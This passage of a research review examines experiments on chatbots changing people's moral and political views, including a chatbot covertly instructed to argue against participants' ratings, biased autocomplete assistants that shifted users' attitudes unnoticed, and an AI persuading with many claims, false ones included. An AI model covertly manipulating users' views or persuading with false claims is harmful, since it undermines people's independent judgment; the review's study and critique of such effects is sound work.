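The researchers had covertly instructed the chatbot to argue against each first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to make the participant more lenient, and if it was below 5, stricter. (At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.) For the 26 people who had conversations in both directions, the averages were:

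| Conversation | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the changes in moral views lasted two weeks and grew. Their effect sizes are unreliable, since the largest one is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text. The averages are a better guide, but the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway.

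This drift is called regression to the mean. Suppose a woman usually rates the manager's favouritism at 6, but she has just lost a promotion and answers 8. In two weeks she will probably answer closer to 6, whatever anyone says to her in the meantime. Low answers tend to rise for the same reason. The steady average for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because it mixes high ratings that drift down with low ones that drift up.

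A standard formula gives a rough idea of how large the drift could be:

expected drift = (1 − *r*) × (first rating − overall average)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's ratings of the same events two weeks apart. If *r* is 0.7 and the overall average is 5.40, as in the neutral conversations, ratings that start at 7.49 would fall by 0.63 without any persuasion, more than the 0.52 they actually fell. Ratings that start at 3.19 would rise by 0.66, a little under half of the actual rise of 1.48. If *r* were 0.9, this drift towards the average would be only about 0.2 in each direction. So drift could account for the whole shift towards leniency, but probably not the whole shift towards strictness.

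Teng and colleagues checked for this problem in their supplement. They split the events from the neutral conversations by whether their initial ratings were above or below 5. Neither group's ratings changed detectably over the five-minute conversation, but the ratings that the chatbot had argued against did. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was not drift, though the result for leniency was borderline (p = 0.045). However, the neutral conversations weren't about the events, so some of the effect could come from thinking about the event for five minutes, whichever way the chatbot argued.

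To see whether the effect lasted two weeks, the researchers compared the second ratings with the third. In the neutral group, who had only talked about cats and dogs, high ratings fell (p = 0.005), while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the neutral group was becoming more lenient and the gap between the two groups was closing. The relevant test is to compare the change from the first rating to the last with the same change for neutral events that started equally high, which the paper doesn't report.

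The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can shift moral ratings in five minutes, but not that it made people more lenient for two weeks. A lasting shift towards strictness is more plausible, but the check supporting it had only about 20 people and was inconclusive. After two weeks, participants who had the two kinds of conversation also showed no overall difference in how much punishment they thought people deserved, which is a little surprising if participants' values had changed.

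Choosing the direction at random would have avoided most of this problem, because drift would have affected both groups alike. Lyu and colleagues chose it at random, and their two groups began with almost identical scores, so regression to the mean can't explain the gaps they found.

Findings about pushes towards the middle may also not apply to pushes towards the extremes. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 could make people hold their political attitudes less strongly but not more strongly. If moral views work the same way, even a well-controlled version of the Hong Kong study would provide little evidence about whether a chatbot can make someone's views more extreme.

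### What happens after two weeks

No experiment in this report followed moral views for longer than about two weeks, but researchers have followed political opinions for months. The largest of these studies is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The human persuaders in this study wrote their own arguments, unlike in most of the earlier comparisons of AI and human advice.

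Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had prompted the AI to persuade by supplying information. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI moved ratings by about 13 points. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters improved to 9.7 after coaching against the AI, though that gain could be due to chance.

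The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The result may not apply to the trolley dilemmas, which leave little room for new facts, but in a quarrel between sisters the chatbot can make many claims about how people behave.

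In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 rated the policies again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the researchers' test of behaviour, an AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

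Other studies have found quite different rates of decay. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the shift in voters' opinions remained after some weeks. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later.

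| Study | What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral inclinations | Two weeks | 59% (deontological), 74% (utilitarian) |
| Lin and colleagues | Opinions about candidates | Weeks | About a third |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Views on policy | Five to ten months | 14% |

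The conspiracy result may be the exception because those conversations gave people evidence against a factual claim, which is a lasting reason to doubt it. Moral dilemmas seem closer to policy questions, where people keep hearing arguments from both sides. If the gaps that Lyu and colleagues found kept shrinking at the same rate, they would halve every three to five weeks and nearly vanish within a year. This projection is crude because it rests on two measurements and forgetting often slows over time, but it still seems more likely than a permanent change.

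Decay matters less if people keep talking to the chatbot. Suppose someone talks to it every two weeks, each conversation shifts their view by the same amount in the same direction, and 60% of the total shift remains by the next conversation. The total shift then levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the effect of one conversation. Later conversations would probably have less effect than the first, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

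### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Lyu and colleagues gave each of their chatbots a moral doctrine, and Teng and colleagues gave theirs a target, so neither experiment shows how an ordinary chatbot affects someone's moral views. Such a chatbot might set out both sides, agree with the user, or push different ways on different days. Any lasting effect could then be much smaller or differ from user to user.

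A chatbot can also influence people without arguing for a conclusion. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 people whether to change US defence spending. Some used a neutral chatbot and others used one that framed the subject in terms of particular values. The framed versions changed people's budget choices relative to the neutral one. The researchers chose the framing, so each framed chatbot was also built to lean one way.

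The closest evidence on ordinary use is a study described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). It found that popular chatbots' answers to simple questions about historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though nobody had prompted the chatbots to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes the shifts as subtle and notes that they can occur even when the summaries are accurate. It is therefore plausible that ordinary chatbots also shift moral views without anyone intending it. However, reading about history is very different from asking whether you wronged your sister, and a subtle shift might not last if it faded like the effect that fell from 13 points to 2.

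## Do people notice the influence, and why do they follow the advice?

A person who knows that a chatbot has swayed her can correct for it by sleeping on the question or asking a friend who hasn't used the same chatbot. If she thinks the judgment is her own, she has no reason to do either. When a friend later agrees with her, she will count that as a second opinion, even if the friend got that view from the same chatbot.

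### Would you have said the same without the advice?

In their 2023 experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. The other 20% in effect said they would have given the opposite verdict, so the researchers could work out what each person thought they would have decided without the advice.

Most of the 80% who said they would have given the same verdict without the advice were probably right. In the footbridge dilemma, approval of the push was 38 points higher when ChatGPT had advised for it than when it had advised against it. If nobody moves against the advice and the unaided approval rate lies somewhere in between, the two kinds of advice changed an average of 19 verdicts in 100, half of that gap. About 81% of people would then have given the same verdict without advice. The 80% figure covers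 both dilemmas and both advisers, so the close match is partly luck, but participants as a group were not far off about how often advice changes a verdict.

Participants were much worse at telling whether the advice had changed their own verdicts. The verdicts they imagined giving without the advice still differed according to which advice they had read, in both dilemmas and with both advisers. If the 20% who admitted a change had been the people whose verdicts had actually changed, this difference would have disappeared. With ChatGPT's advice, the gap between the groups given opposing advice was not detectably smaller for the imagined verdicts than for the real ones.

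A comparison with pure guessing is useful here. If a random 20% of people reverse their verdicts, an approval rate of *p* becomes:

0.8 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.6 × *p* + 0.2

A gap of 38 points would then shrink to 0.6 × 38, or about 23. With fewer than 100 people in a typical group, the researchers might have missed a drop of that size, so the answers about ChatGPT are compatible with people having no idea whether the advice had swayed them personally. People who thought a moral advisor had written the answer did somewhat better, since in the footbridge dilemma their imagined verdicts depended clearly less on the advice than their real ones did.

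Krügel and colleagues conclude that users underestimate ChatGPT's influence and adopt its random stance as their own. Participants might have denied being influenced just to look consistent, having given a verdict a minute earlier, but their answers to another survey question count against this as the whole explanation. When asked about the other participants, 67% said that those people would have judged the same without advice, an answer that does nothing to make the respondent look consistent. The figure was 13 points higher when participants answered about themselves. Concern for their image might explain the difference, but so might a sincere belief that their own views are steadier than most people's. That belief seems to have been common, since 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

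The bigger problem is that participants read the advice before they had formed a view, so they had no unaided verdict to remember. At best, they could consult their present opinion, which the advice had already shaped. A better test would record people's verdicts, give them advice some weeks later, and then pay them for recalling their original verdicts correctly. The payment would weaken any wish to appear consistent. If their recollections still leaned towards the advice, the most likely reason would be that they hadn't noticed their views change.

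### Spoken and written answers

Another way to find out whether people have changed their minds is to compare what they say in front of others with what they write down privately. The method goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The right answer was obvious, yet participants went along with the group on about a third of those rounds. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately. Much of the conformity was therefore public compliance, in which people agree aloud while keeping their own view, rather than private acceptance.

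*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to moral dilemmas with 165 people in Russia. Each participant judged 18 variations on the trolley problem. A control group judged them alone. In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six people secretly working for the researchers, and answered after four of them. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, all six gave the same answer, one that most Russians would reject.

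Two further groups heard the same answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI system. A hidden assistant was actually playing recordings of a robotic voice. One version gave only its answer, while the other added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. In all three groups, participants answered aloud and then filled in an individual form.

| Source of the answers | Conformity score (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
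|---|---|---|
| Human group | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

By this score, the AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as six unanimous people, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI that gave no reasons had clearly less influence. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people in the human group mostly complied in public, whereas those who heard the AI's reasons "genuinely updated their moral judgements".

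The 2.6% figure supports that conclusion only if these people conformed at all. The gap between what participants said and what they wrote was even smaller when the AI gave no reasons, because those participants mostly ignored the AI and had no reason to write something different from what they had said. A small gap can therefore come from either accepting or rejecting the advice, and only the conformity score distinguishes the two.

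Even where people did conform, comparing their spoken answers with their private written ones favours the AI. Answering on a private form relieves the pressure of disagreeing with six faces on a screen, but it makes less difference with a recording, because few people mind contradicting a machine aloud. One participant in the group without reasons said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." People who went along with the AI because it sounded learned, or because they wanted to finish the session, would have had no reason to write something different a moment later. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which people's answers remained shifted two weeks after the last conversation, is a better test of private acceptance.

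The conformity score is also hard to interpret. It measures how far a participant's answers lay from a set of "predicted" responses, and the paper treats a small distance as conformity. But the paper also says that the predicted responses came from the control group, who had heard no one else's answers. If so, a small distance would mean that people had resisted the influence, and the AI that gave no reasons would be the most persuasive of the three. The paper doesn't settle the question, but the researchers probably measured the distance from the scripted answers, since they chose these to oppose the control group's, and the interviews fit that reading.

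The paper is also unclear about what the scripted answers were. It calls them deontological, yet one sample justification is that an option "preserves more lives", and the discussion says that the AI led people towards utilitarian decisions. Nor does the paper define how much the spoken and written answers had to differ for the difference to count. All seven authors work at the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. They declare no conflict of interest and name no funder. The unclear scoring is a better reason for caution than the employer, since it isn't obvious which result would have suited the bank.

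The interviews are more informative about awareness. Venerina and colleagues interviewed 20 people from each of the three groups and discarded three poor recordings. People in the human group described pressure, anxiety and fear of judgment, so they knew they were being influenced. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons agreed that these contained "something of a hint" but felt the decision was entirely their own. The paper presents these selected quotations only as illustrations. If they are typical, people notice social pressure because it is unpleasant, but have no comparable signal that an AI's argument is influencing them.

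This difference matters when a group votes by secret ballot. The ballot can reveal views that people suppress in a meeting but still hold privately, but it can't recover views that a chatbot has changed, because people will then vote for what the chatbot advised.

### Equal ratings are weak evidence of unawareness

In the Hong Kong experiment, a chatbot covertly argued against people's first ratings of events such as a manager's favouritism. Teng and colleagues say that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. Their evidence is that participants liked the persuading chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it about as convincing.

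But people can like a persuader while knowing that he is trying to persuade them. The ratings also compare very different conversations. It is hard to say what "convincing" means for a chatbot that asks whether you prefer cats or dogs, or why an argument about favouritism should score higher. And with 53 participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the ratings were equal.

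A direct way to test whether participants noticed the influence would have been to ask them at the end what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. Some may have noticed, since it had opposed them in up to four conversations. The experiment does show that people can change their ratings without finding a persuader unusually convincing.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The most thorough evidence on awareness comes from studies of writing assistants. The assistants in these studies only suggest the next few words and don't give advice. The studies concern political and social opinions, but some of the questions are moral, such as whether the death penalty should be legal.

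Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts, as judged by 500 other people, leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey of their attitudes afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased or that it was influencing them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, thought this was because writing with help feels like expressing your own thoughts.

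Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University then led a team including Naaman and Jakesch in testing whether a warning would help. Their paper, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), covers two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

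In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote without help. Others were offered suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour testing, and could choose whether to accept them. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the influence didn't come only from learning new arguments.

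The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. The comparison between this group and unaided writers is not randomised, because users chose whether to accept suggestions. But those who rejected every suggestion were presumably more likely than others to disagree with the assistant, which would make a shift towards its position harder to find and so makes the result more convincing.

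In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who used the biased assistant, which used GPT-4 to write its suggestions, shifted from their earlier positions towards its side, while the control group did not. Most users still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

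This is better evidence than the imagined verdicts in the ChatGPT experiment because the researchers had recorded what people thought beforehand. But it still relies on self-reports. Someone persuaded by a biased argument will naturally find it balanced, and some people may have suspected an influence they didn't want to admit.

The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither group shifted any less. This is evidence against the suspicion that people knew they were going along with the assistant. If they had known, the later warning would have given them a respectable excuse to return to their old opinion, but they didn't return to it. Either they didn't connect the warning with their own view, or they already held the new one by then. A warning may also be too vague to act on, because people can know that a tool leans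 one way without knowing how far it has moved them.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible mechanisms. People may adjust their attitude to fit what they have written. They may infer what they think from what they have written. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms. The first two depend on the person's own writing, so they would not apply to someone who only reads a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel with her sister. They might apply if she then asks the chatbot to help her write her sister a letter.

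### Whether the reasons make a difference

If people follow advice because its reasons persuade them, bad reasons should put them off, so they will catch some of an adviser's errors. They lose that check if they follow advice without much regard to the reasons. Krügel and colleagues tested whether the reasons matter in their follow-up to the ChatGPT experiment, again with the footbridge dilemma. They took one of ChatGPT's old answers in favour of the sacrifice and one against it. Some participants read the full answer, while others read only the sentence with the recommendation. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

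| Adviser named | Reasons given? | Approved after advice for the push | Approved after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Advice without reasons worked at least as well as advice with them. For ChatGPT, the gap was 11 points larger without reasons, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way if the groups were about equal in size. Giving reasons might therefore have reduced ChatGPT's influence by as much as 24 points or increased it by about 2. Although this difference is not statistically detectable, the range makes a large benefit from giving reasons very unlikely in this setting.

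Participants noticed the reasons. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 when it came with an argument and 3.29 when it didn't, but they didn't follow the advice with an argument more often.

Krügel and colleagues propose that people followed the advice to escape a hard choice. Both options in the dilemma are terrible, so deciding is unpleasant and any recommendation brings relief. On this account, people take the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. As evidence, the researchers cite ratings from participants who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 when it included reasons), but they rated the identical text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers suggest that people who had followed a chatbot needed to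 justify doing so, and settled on the quality of its argument as their reason.

The followers of ChatGPT may have rated the text higher without rationalising anything. People who doubt a chatbot's authority may follow it mainly when they find its argument good, while people who respect an adviser may follow even an argument they find weak. Krügel and colleagues reply that random assignment makes such differences unlikely, but they assigned people at random to advisers, not to following or ignoring the advice. The plausibility ratings for the argued advice differed by only 0.19 points across all participants, compared with 0.52 among the followers. Both explanations predict that pattern, so we can't tell from the ratings which is correct.

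The idea that people follow advice to escape a hard choice is also largely untested. *Justification optional*, the journal version of the paper, says only that advice "might" offer an easy way out. In experiments by Tamura and colleagues and by Ikeda, people who struggled to decide were more easily swayed, which fits the idea. But someone who finds a question difficult is often almost evenly torn between the answers, so a small push either way will decide the verdict whether or not the advice brings relief.

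If advice relieves distress, negative feelings should rise less in people who receive it. Venerina and colleagues measured participants' feelings before and after the dilemmas. Negative feelings rose in all four groups, and they rose no more in the control group, which heard no other answers, than in the rest. The three groups that heard other answers also didn't differ in how much mental effort they reported. These results are only weak evidence against the escape theory, though, because those participants mostly heard answers they thought were wrong, which would have given them little comfort.

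Participants may simply have treated the advice as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. The researchers showed them one recommendation about one dilemma and immediately asked for a verdict. Anyone eager to give the right answer could follow the recommendation without caring who had written it or why. This would explain why all four kinds of advice in the table worked so well. It would also help to explain why Wolff found much smaller effects, since advice that switched sides over nine dilemmas gave no consistent hint. An effect of this kind would disappear outside a study. It can't be the full explanation, because the shifts that Lyu and colleagues found were still there two weeks later, but it could account for a good part of the 54 points.

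### Reconciling the two results on reasons

The Sberbank study contradicts the ChatGPT follow-up on this point. In Moscow, the AI that gave reasons influenced people much more than the one that did not (*d* = 0.80). If the conformity score measures what it was intended to measure, the contradiction needs explaining.

The most likely explanation is that the studies differed in how often people received advice. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment received one recommendation. A single surprising recommendation doesn't make an adviser look broken, because a reader can assume there is a sensible reason for it. In the Sberbank study, the AI gave an answer that most people would reject on 12 of 18 dilemmas, and without reasons it soon sounded like a faulty machine. In interviews, participants called it insufficiently trained or "soulless". A sentence about minimising harm would have shown that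 a strange answer was at least deliberate. On this account, reasons add little to advice that people already take seriously, but they preserve an adviser's credibility when its answers repeatedly contradict what people believe.

The surprising content of the advice can't explain the difference unless the repetition also played a part. Most people would also reject ChatGPT's advice to push the man, but the bare version still raised approval to 77%.

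Participants in both studies may not have needed to be given reasons because the dilemmas made them obvious. In a trolley case, everyone can see that five is more than one, so a participant who reads only "it is right to sacrifice one person" can work out the reason. The question of whether to break a promise to a friend doesn't come with such an obvious argument, so advice without reasons might persuade fewer people. The medium could matter too, since written text from a famous product may be more persuasive than a robotic voice on a call.

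An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people either one dilemma or eighteen, offering advice with or without reasons, and including everyday quarrels as well as trolley problems. If repetition is the explanation, reasons should make little difference on the first dilemma and more on each later one. That result would be relevant to real chatbots, because people consult them many times and they nearly always give reasons.

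### People agree less when they think an AI is judging

This influence is surprising given what people say about AI in moral roles. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people rated how much they would prefer an AI in a moral role. The average rating was 46.9 when the AI's task was to check that others followed moral rules, but 34.5 when it had to make the moral decisions itself. When asked for their reasons, 35% of those considering the checking role mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering the deciding role. People who ask an AI about a family quarrel may also value its lack of ulterior motives, since every relative they could ask has a stake in the answer.

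In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected responses to moral scenarios from humans and language models, then asked 230 people to guess the source of each response and say whether they agreed with it. People agreed less with the judgments they believed a machine had made.

But the participants were guessing at the source, so their reactions to the judgments may have shaped their guesses, rather than the other way around. Someone who finds a judgment cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. *A moral Turing test* (2026), a later series of experiments on the same question published by Google DeepMind, found that people could tell human from machine justifications more often than chance, but with less than 75% accuracy. It found no overall tendency to agree more with one than the other.

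Krügel and colleagues randomly assigned whether advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor, which is necessary for testing whether the label itself lowers agreement. Their papers report no significant difference between the two labels, but the advice moved people less under ChatGPT's name in all three comparisons, by 17 points in the original experiment and by 14 (with reasons) and 5 (without) in the follow-up. The precision-weighted average difference is about 11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8. The AI label therefore probably does reduce the advice's influence, at least on this dilemma, but only by about a fifth. Wolff found no general reduction across a larger set of dilemmas.

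Disliking the idea of an AI moral adviser, then, does little to protect people who are already reading its advice, and nothing when they don't know where the advice came from. Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked adults to rate moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4 without naming the source. They rated GPT-4's reasoning as better on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written some of the texts and asked which, participants guessed better than chance. Aharoni and Fernandes suspect that people recognized the AI's texts by their high quality.

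Outside an experiment, nobody asks readers to guess where the advice came from. If Ruth repeats a chatbot's reasoning to Omar in her own words, he will take it as her opinion and weigh it accordingly.

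## Do AI advisers push everyone in the same direction?

AI advice can change many people's moral judgments without making those judgments more alike. Suppose Ruth and Omar each ask a chatbot whether to keep a promise, describing the same situation in different words, and it tells Ruth to break it and Omar to keep it. If both follow the advice, they will disagree afterwards. So the effect of AI advice on independence depends on both how often different users get the same advice and how readily they follow it.

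### Three kinds of adviser

In a simple model, people without advice split evenly on each question, and knowing one person's verdict doesn't help predict another's. With advice, each person adopts the adviser's verdict with probability *a*, the adoption share, and otherwise keeps her own.

A uniform adviser gives everyone the same verdict. Two people both adopt it with probability *a*², and then they are certain to agree. Otherwise at least one of them is relying on her own verdict, which matches the other person's half the time. So:

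probability of agreeing = *a*² + (1 − *a*²) / 2

If the adviser favours each side equally often over many questions, the correlation between two people's verdicts is *a*², where *a* is the adoption share. This correlation equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree. The adoption share in the first footbridge experiment was 38%, which gives a correlation of about 0.14, so two people would agree 57% of the time instead of 50%.

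A random adviser tosses a coin for each user. It can be just as persuasive, but the correlation is zero because Ruth and Omar get unrelated advice. They still agree half the time, even though a coin toss now determines 38% of all verdicts.

A flattering AI adviser repeats each user's existing view. Following its advice changes nobody's verdict, so people's verdicts remain as independent of one another as before.

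Real chatbots can fall between the uniform and the random adviser. Let *r* be the share of pairs of users who get the same advice minus the share who get opposite advice. As long as the advice doesn't depend on what the user thinks:

correlation between two people's verdicts = *a*² × *r*

The uniform adviser has an *r* of 1, and the random adviser has an *r* of 0. In the 2023 experiment, participants were equally likely to read ChatGPT's answer for the sacrifice or its answer against, so *r* was about 0. ChatGPT's advice changed participants' judgments a lot, but it didn't push them all in the same direction.

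Nobody knows how evenly ChatGPT's answers were divided in 2022 outside the experiment. Krügel and colleagues compare following such advice to "the toss of a potentially unfair coin", and the effect on independence depends on how unfair the coin is. If a chatbot favours one side in 80% of conversations, two users get the same advice 68% of the time and opposite advice 32% of the time. That makes *r* 0.36 and the correlation about 0.05.

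### How steady one model's verdicts are

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, about the switch and footbridge dilemmas 1,000 times each, always in the same words. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-mini, which works through a problem in steps before answering, four months later. The researchers told both models to answer only yes or no. The last column of the table is calculated from the yes and no answers alone.

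| Dilemma | Model | Yes, sacrifice one | No | Evaded or refused | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% | 0.02 |
| Switch | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 11.0% | 1.00 |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 40.5% | 0.12 |

Each model split its answers almost evenly on one dilemma and gave the same answer every time on the other, so it makes little sense to call a model consistent or inconsistent in general, even across two dilemmas this similar. If one person had asked GPT-4o about the footbridge and another had asked o1-mini, they would have got opposite advice more often than the same advice (*r* = −0.35).

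Pfeffer and colleagues interpret the results as a utilitarian shift that came with better reasoning. Two models and one wording per dilemma are thin evidence for that, and Pfeffer and colleagues call for tests of many more models. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on the same dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies, and its subtitle describes "context-sensitive patterns beyond utilitarian bias".

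The speed of the change matters more here than its direction. The share of yes answers in the switch dilemma rose from 42% to 99% between one model and the next. Pfeffer and colleagues argue that people trust the ChatGPT brand rather than a particular version, and assume that updates are improvements. If so, one update could change the advice that hundreds of millions of people get at about the same time, whereas priests and newspaper columnists change their minds at different times.

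Both models are now old, and few users demand a one-word answer. Without that demand, a chatbot may discuss both sides or decline to choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the models occasionally replied that they had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to pick an option. A chatbot that doesn't take a side gives people less to follow, so its adoption share should be lower, no matter how consistent its answers would be if it were made to choose.

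Asking the same question 1,000 times also doesn't show what happens when users choose their own words. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a survey on moral values over 1,000 times. Its self-reported politics were "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs, but "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Either set of runs alone would have suggested that the model's politics were fixed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a model's moral choices can depend on whether the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

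In a more recent test, *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) put 218 dilemmas to 13 models in two versions each. The versions differ in what happens if the person asking does nothing, which would also vary among real users. For example, a deer is suffering on the road after a driver hit it, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the other, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that consistently favours ending the deer's suffering answers yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that answers no both times favours inaction whatever the outcome, and one that answers yes both times favours action.

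| Model | Favoured the same outcome both times | Favoured inaction both times | Favoured action both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 18% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| GLM-4.6 | 72% | 25% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 44% | 55% | 1% |

These figures give estimates of *r*. Suppose two people face the same choice, except that one must act to bring about an outcome and the other must act to prevent it. If both ask Claude Sonnet 4.5, its advice will favour the same outcome in 82% of cases and opposite outcomes in 18%, so *r* is about 0.63. For the first five models in the table, *r* ranges from 0.45 to 0.71. With an adoption share of 38%, the correlation between the two people's verdicts would be between 0.06 and 0.10, compared with 0.14 for a perfectly uniform adviser.

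The figure is probably higher for ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues chose hard cases. They had a language model answer each dilemma as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a deontologist, and kept only the dilemmas where at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They also made the models answer without reasoning. When they let eight of the models reason step by step first, the average share of dilemmas with the same outcome both times rose from 64% to 72%.

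### Slants that different companies' models share

Models can all score high in the first column of that table and still disagree with each other. One could consistently favour killing the deer while another consistently opposes it. A person who uses Claude and a friend who uses Grok might then still get independent advice. Most of the available evidence on agreement between models is about whether they lean the same way, not how often they give the same verdict on the same case.

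Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested for such leanings. They gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The dilemmas included whether to report unethical practices at work and whether to allow assisted suicide. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. People also have this preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. The result held in a second study with reworded dilemmas and in a third that used everyday quarrels from an online forum.

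If many models lean towards inaction, switching to another company's chatbot provides little protection. With an adoption share of 38%, an adviser that always recommended inaction would raise the share of people who do nothing from 50% to 69%. A second chatbot with the same slant would repeat the advice.

The results from Lee and colleagues suggest that the slant is common but not universal. Ten of their 13 models favoured inaction both times more often than they favoured action both times. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 did each about equally often, and Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly leaned towards action. In five of the models, the rate of omission bias averaged 16.6% on the dilemmas selected for disagreement, but 7.5% on a random sample drawn before that selection.

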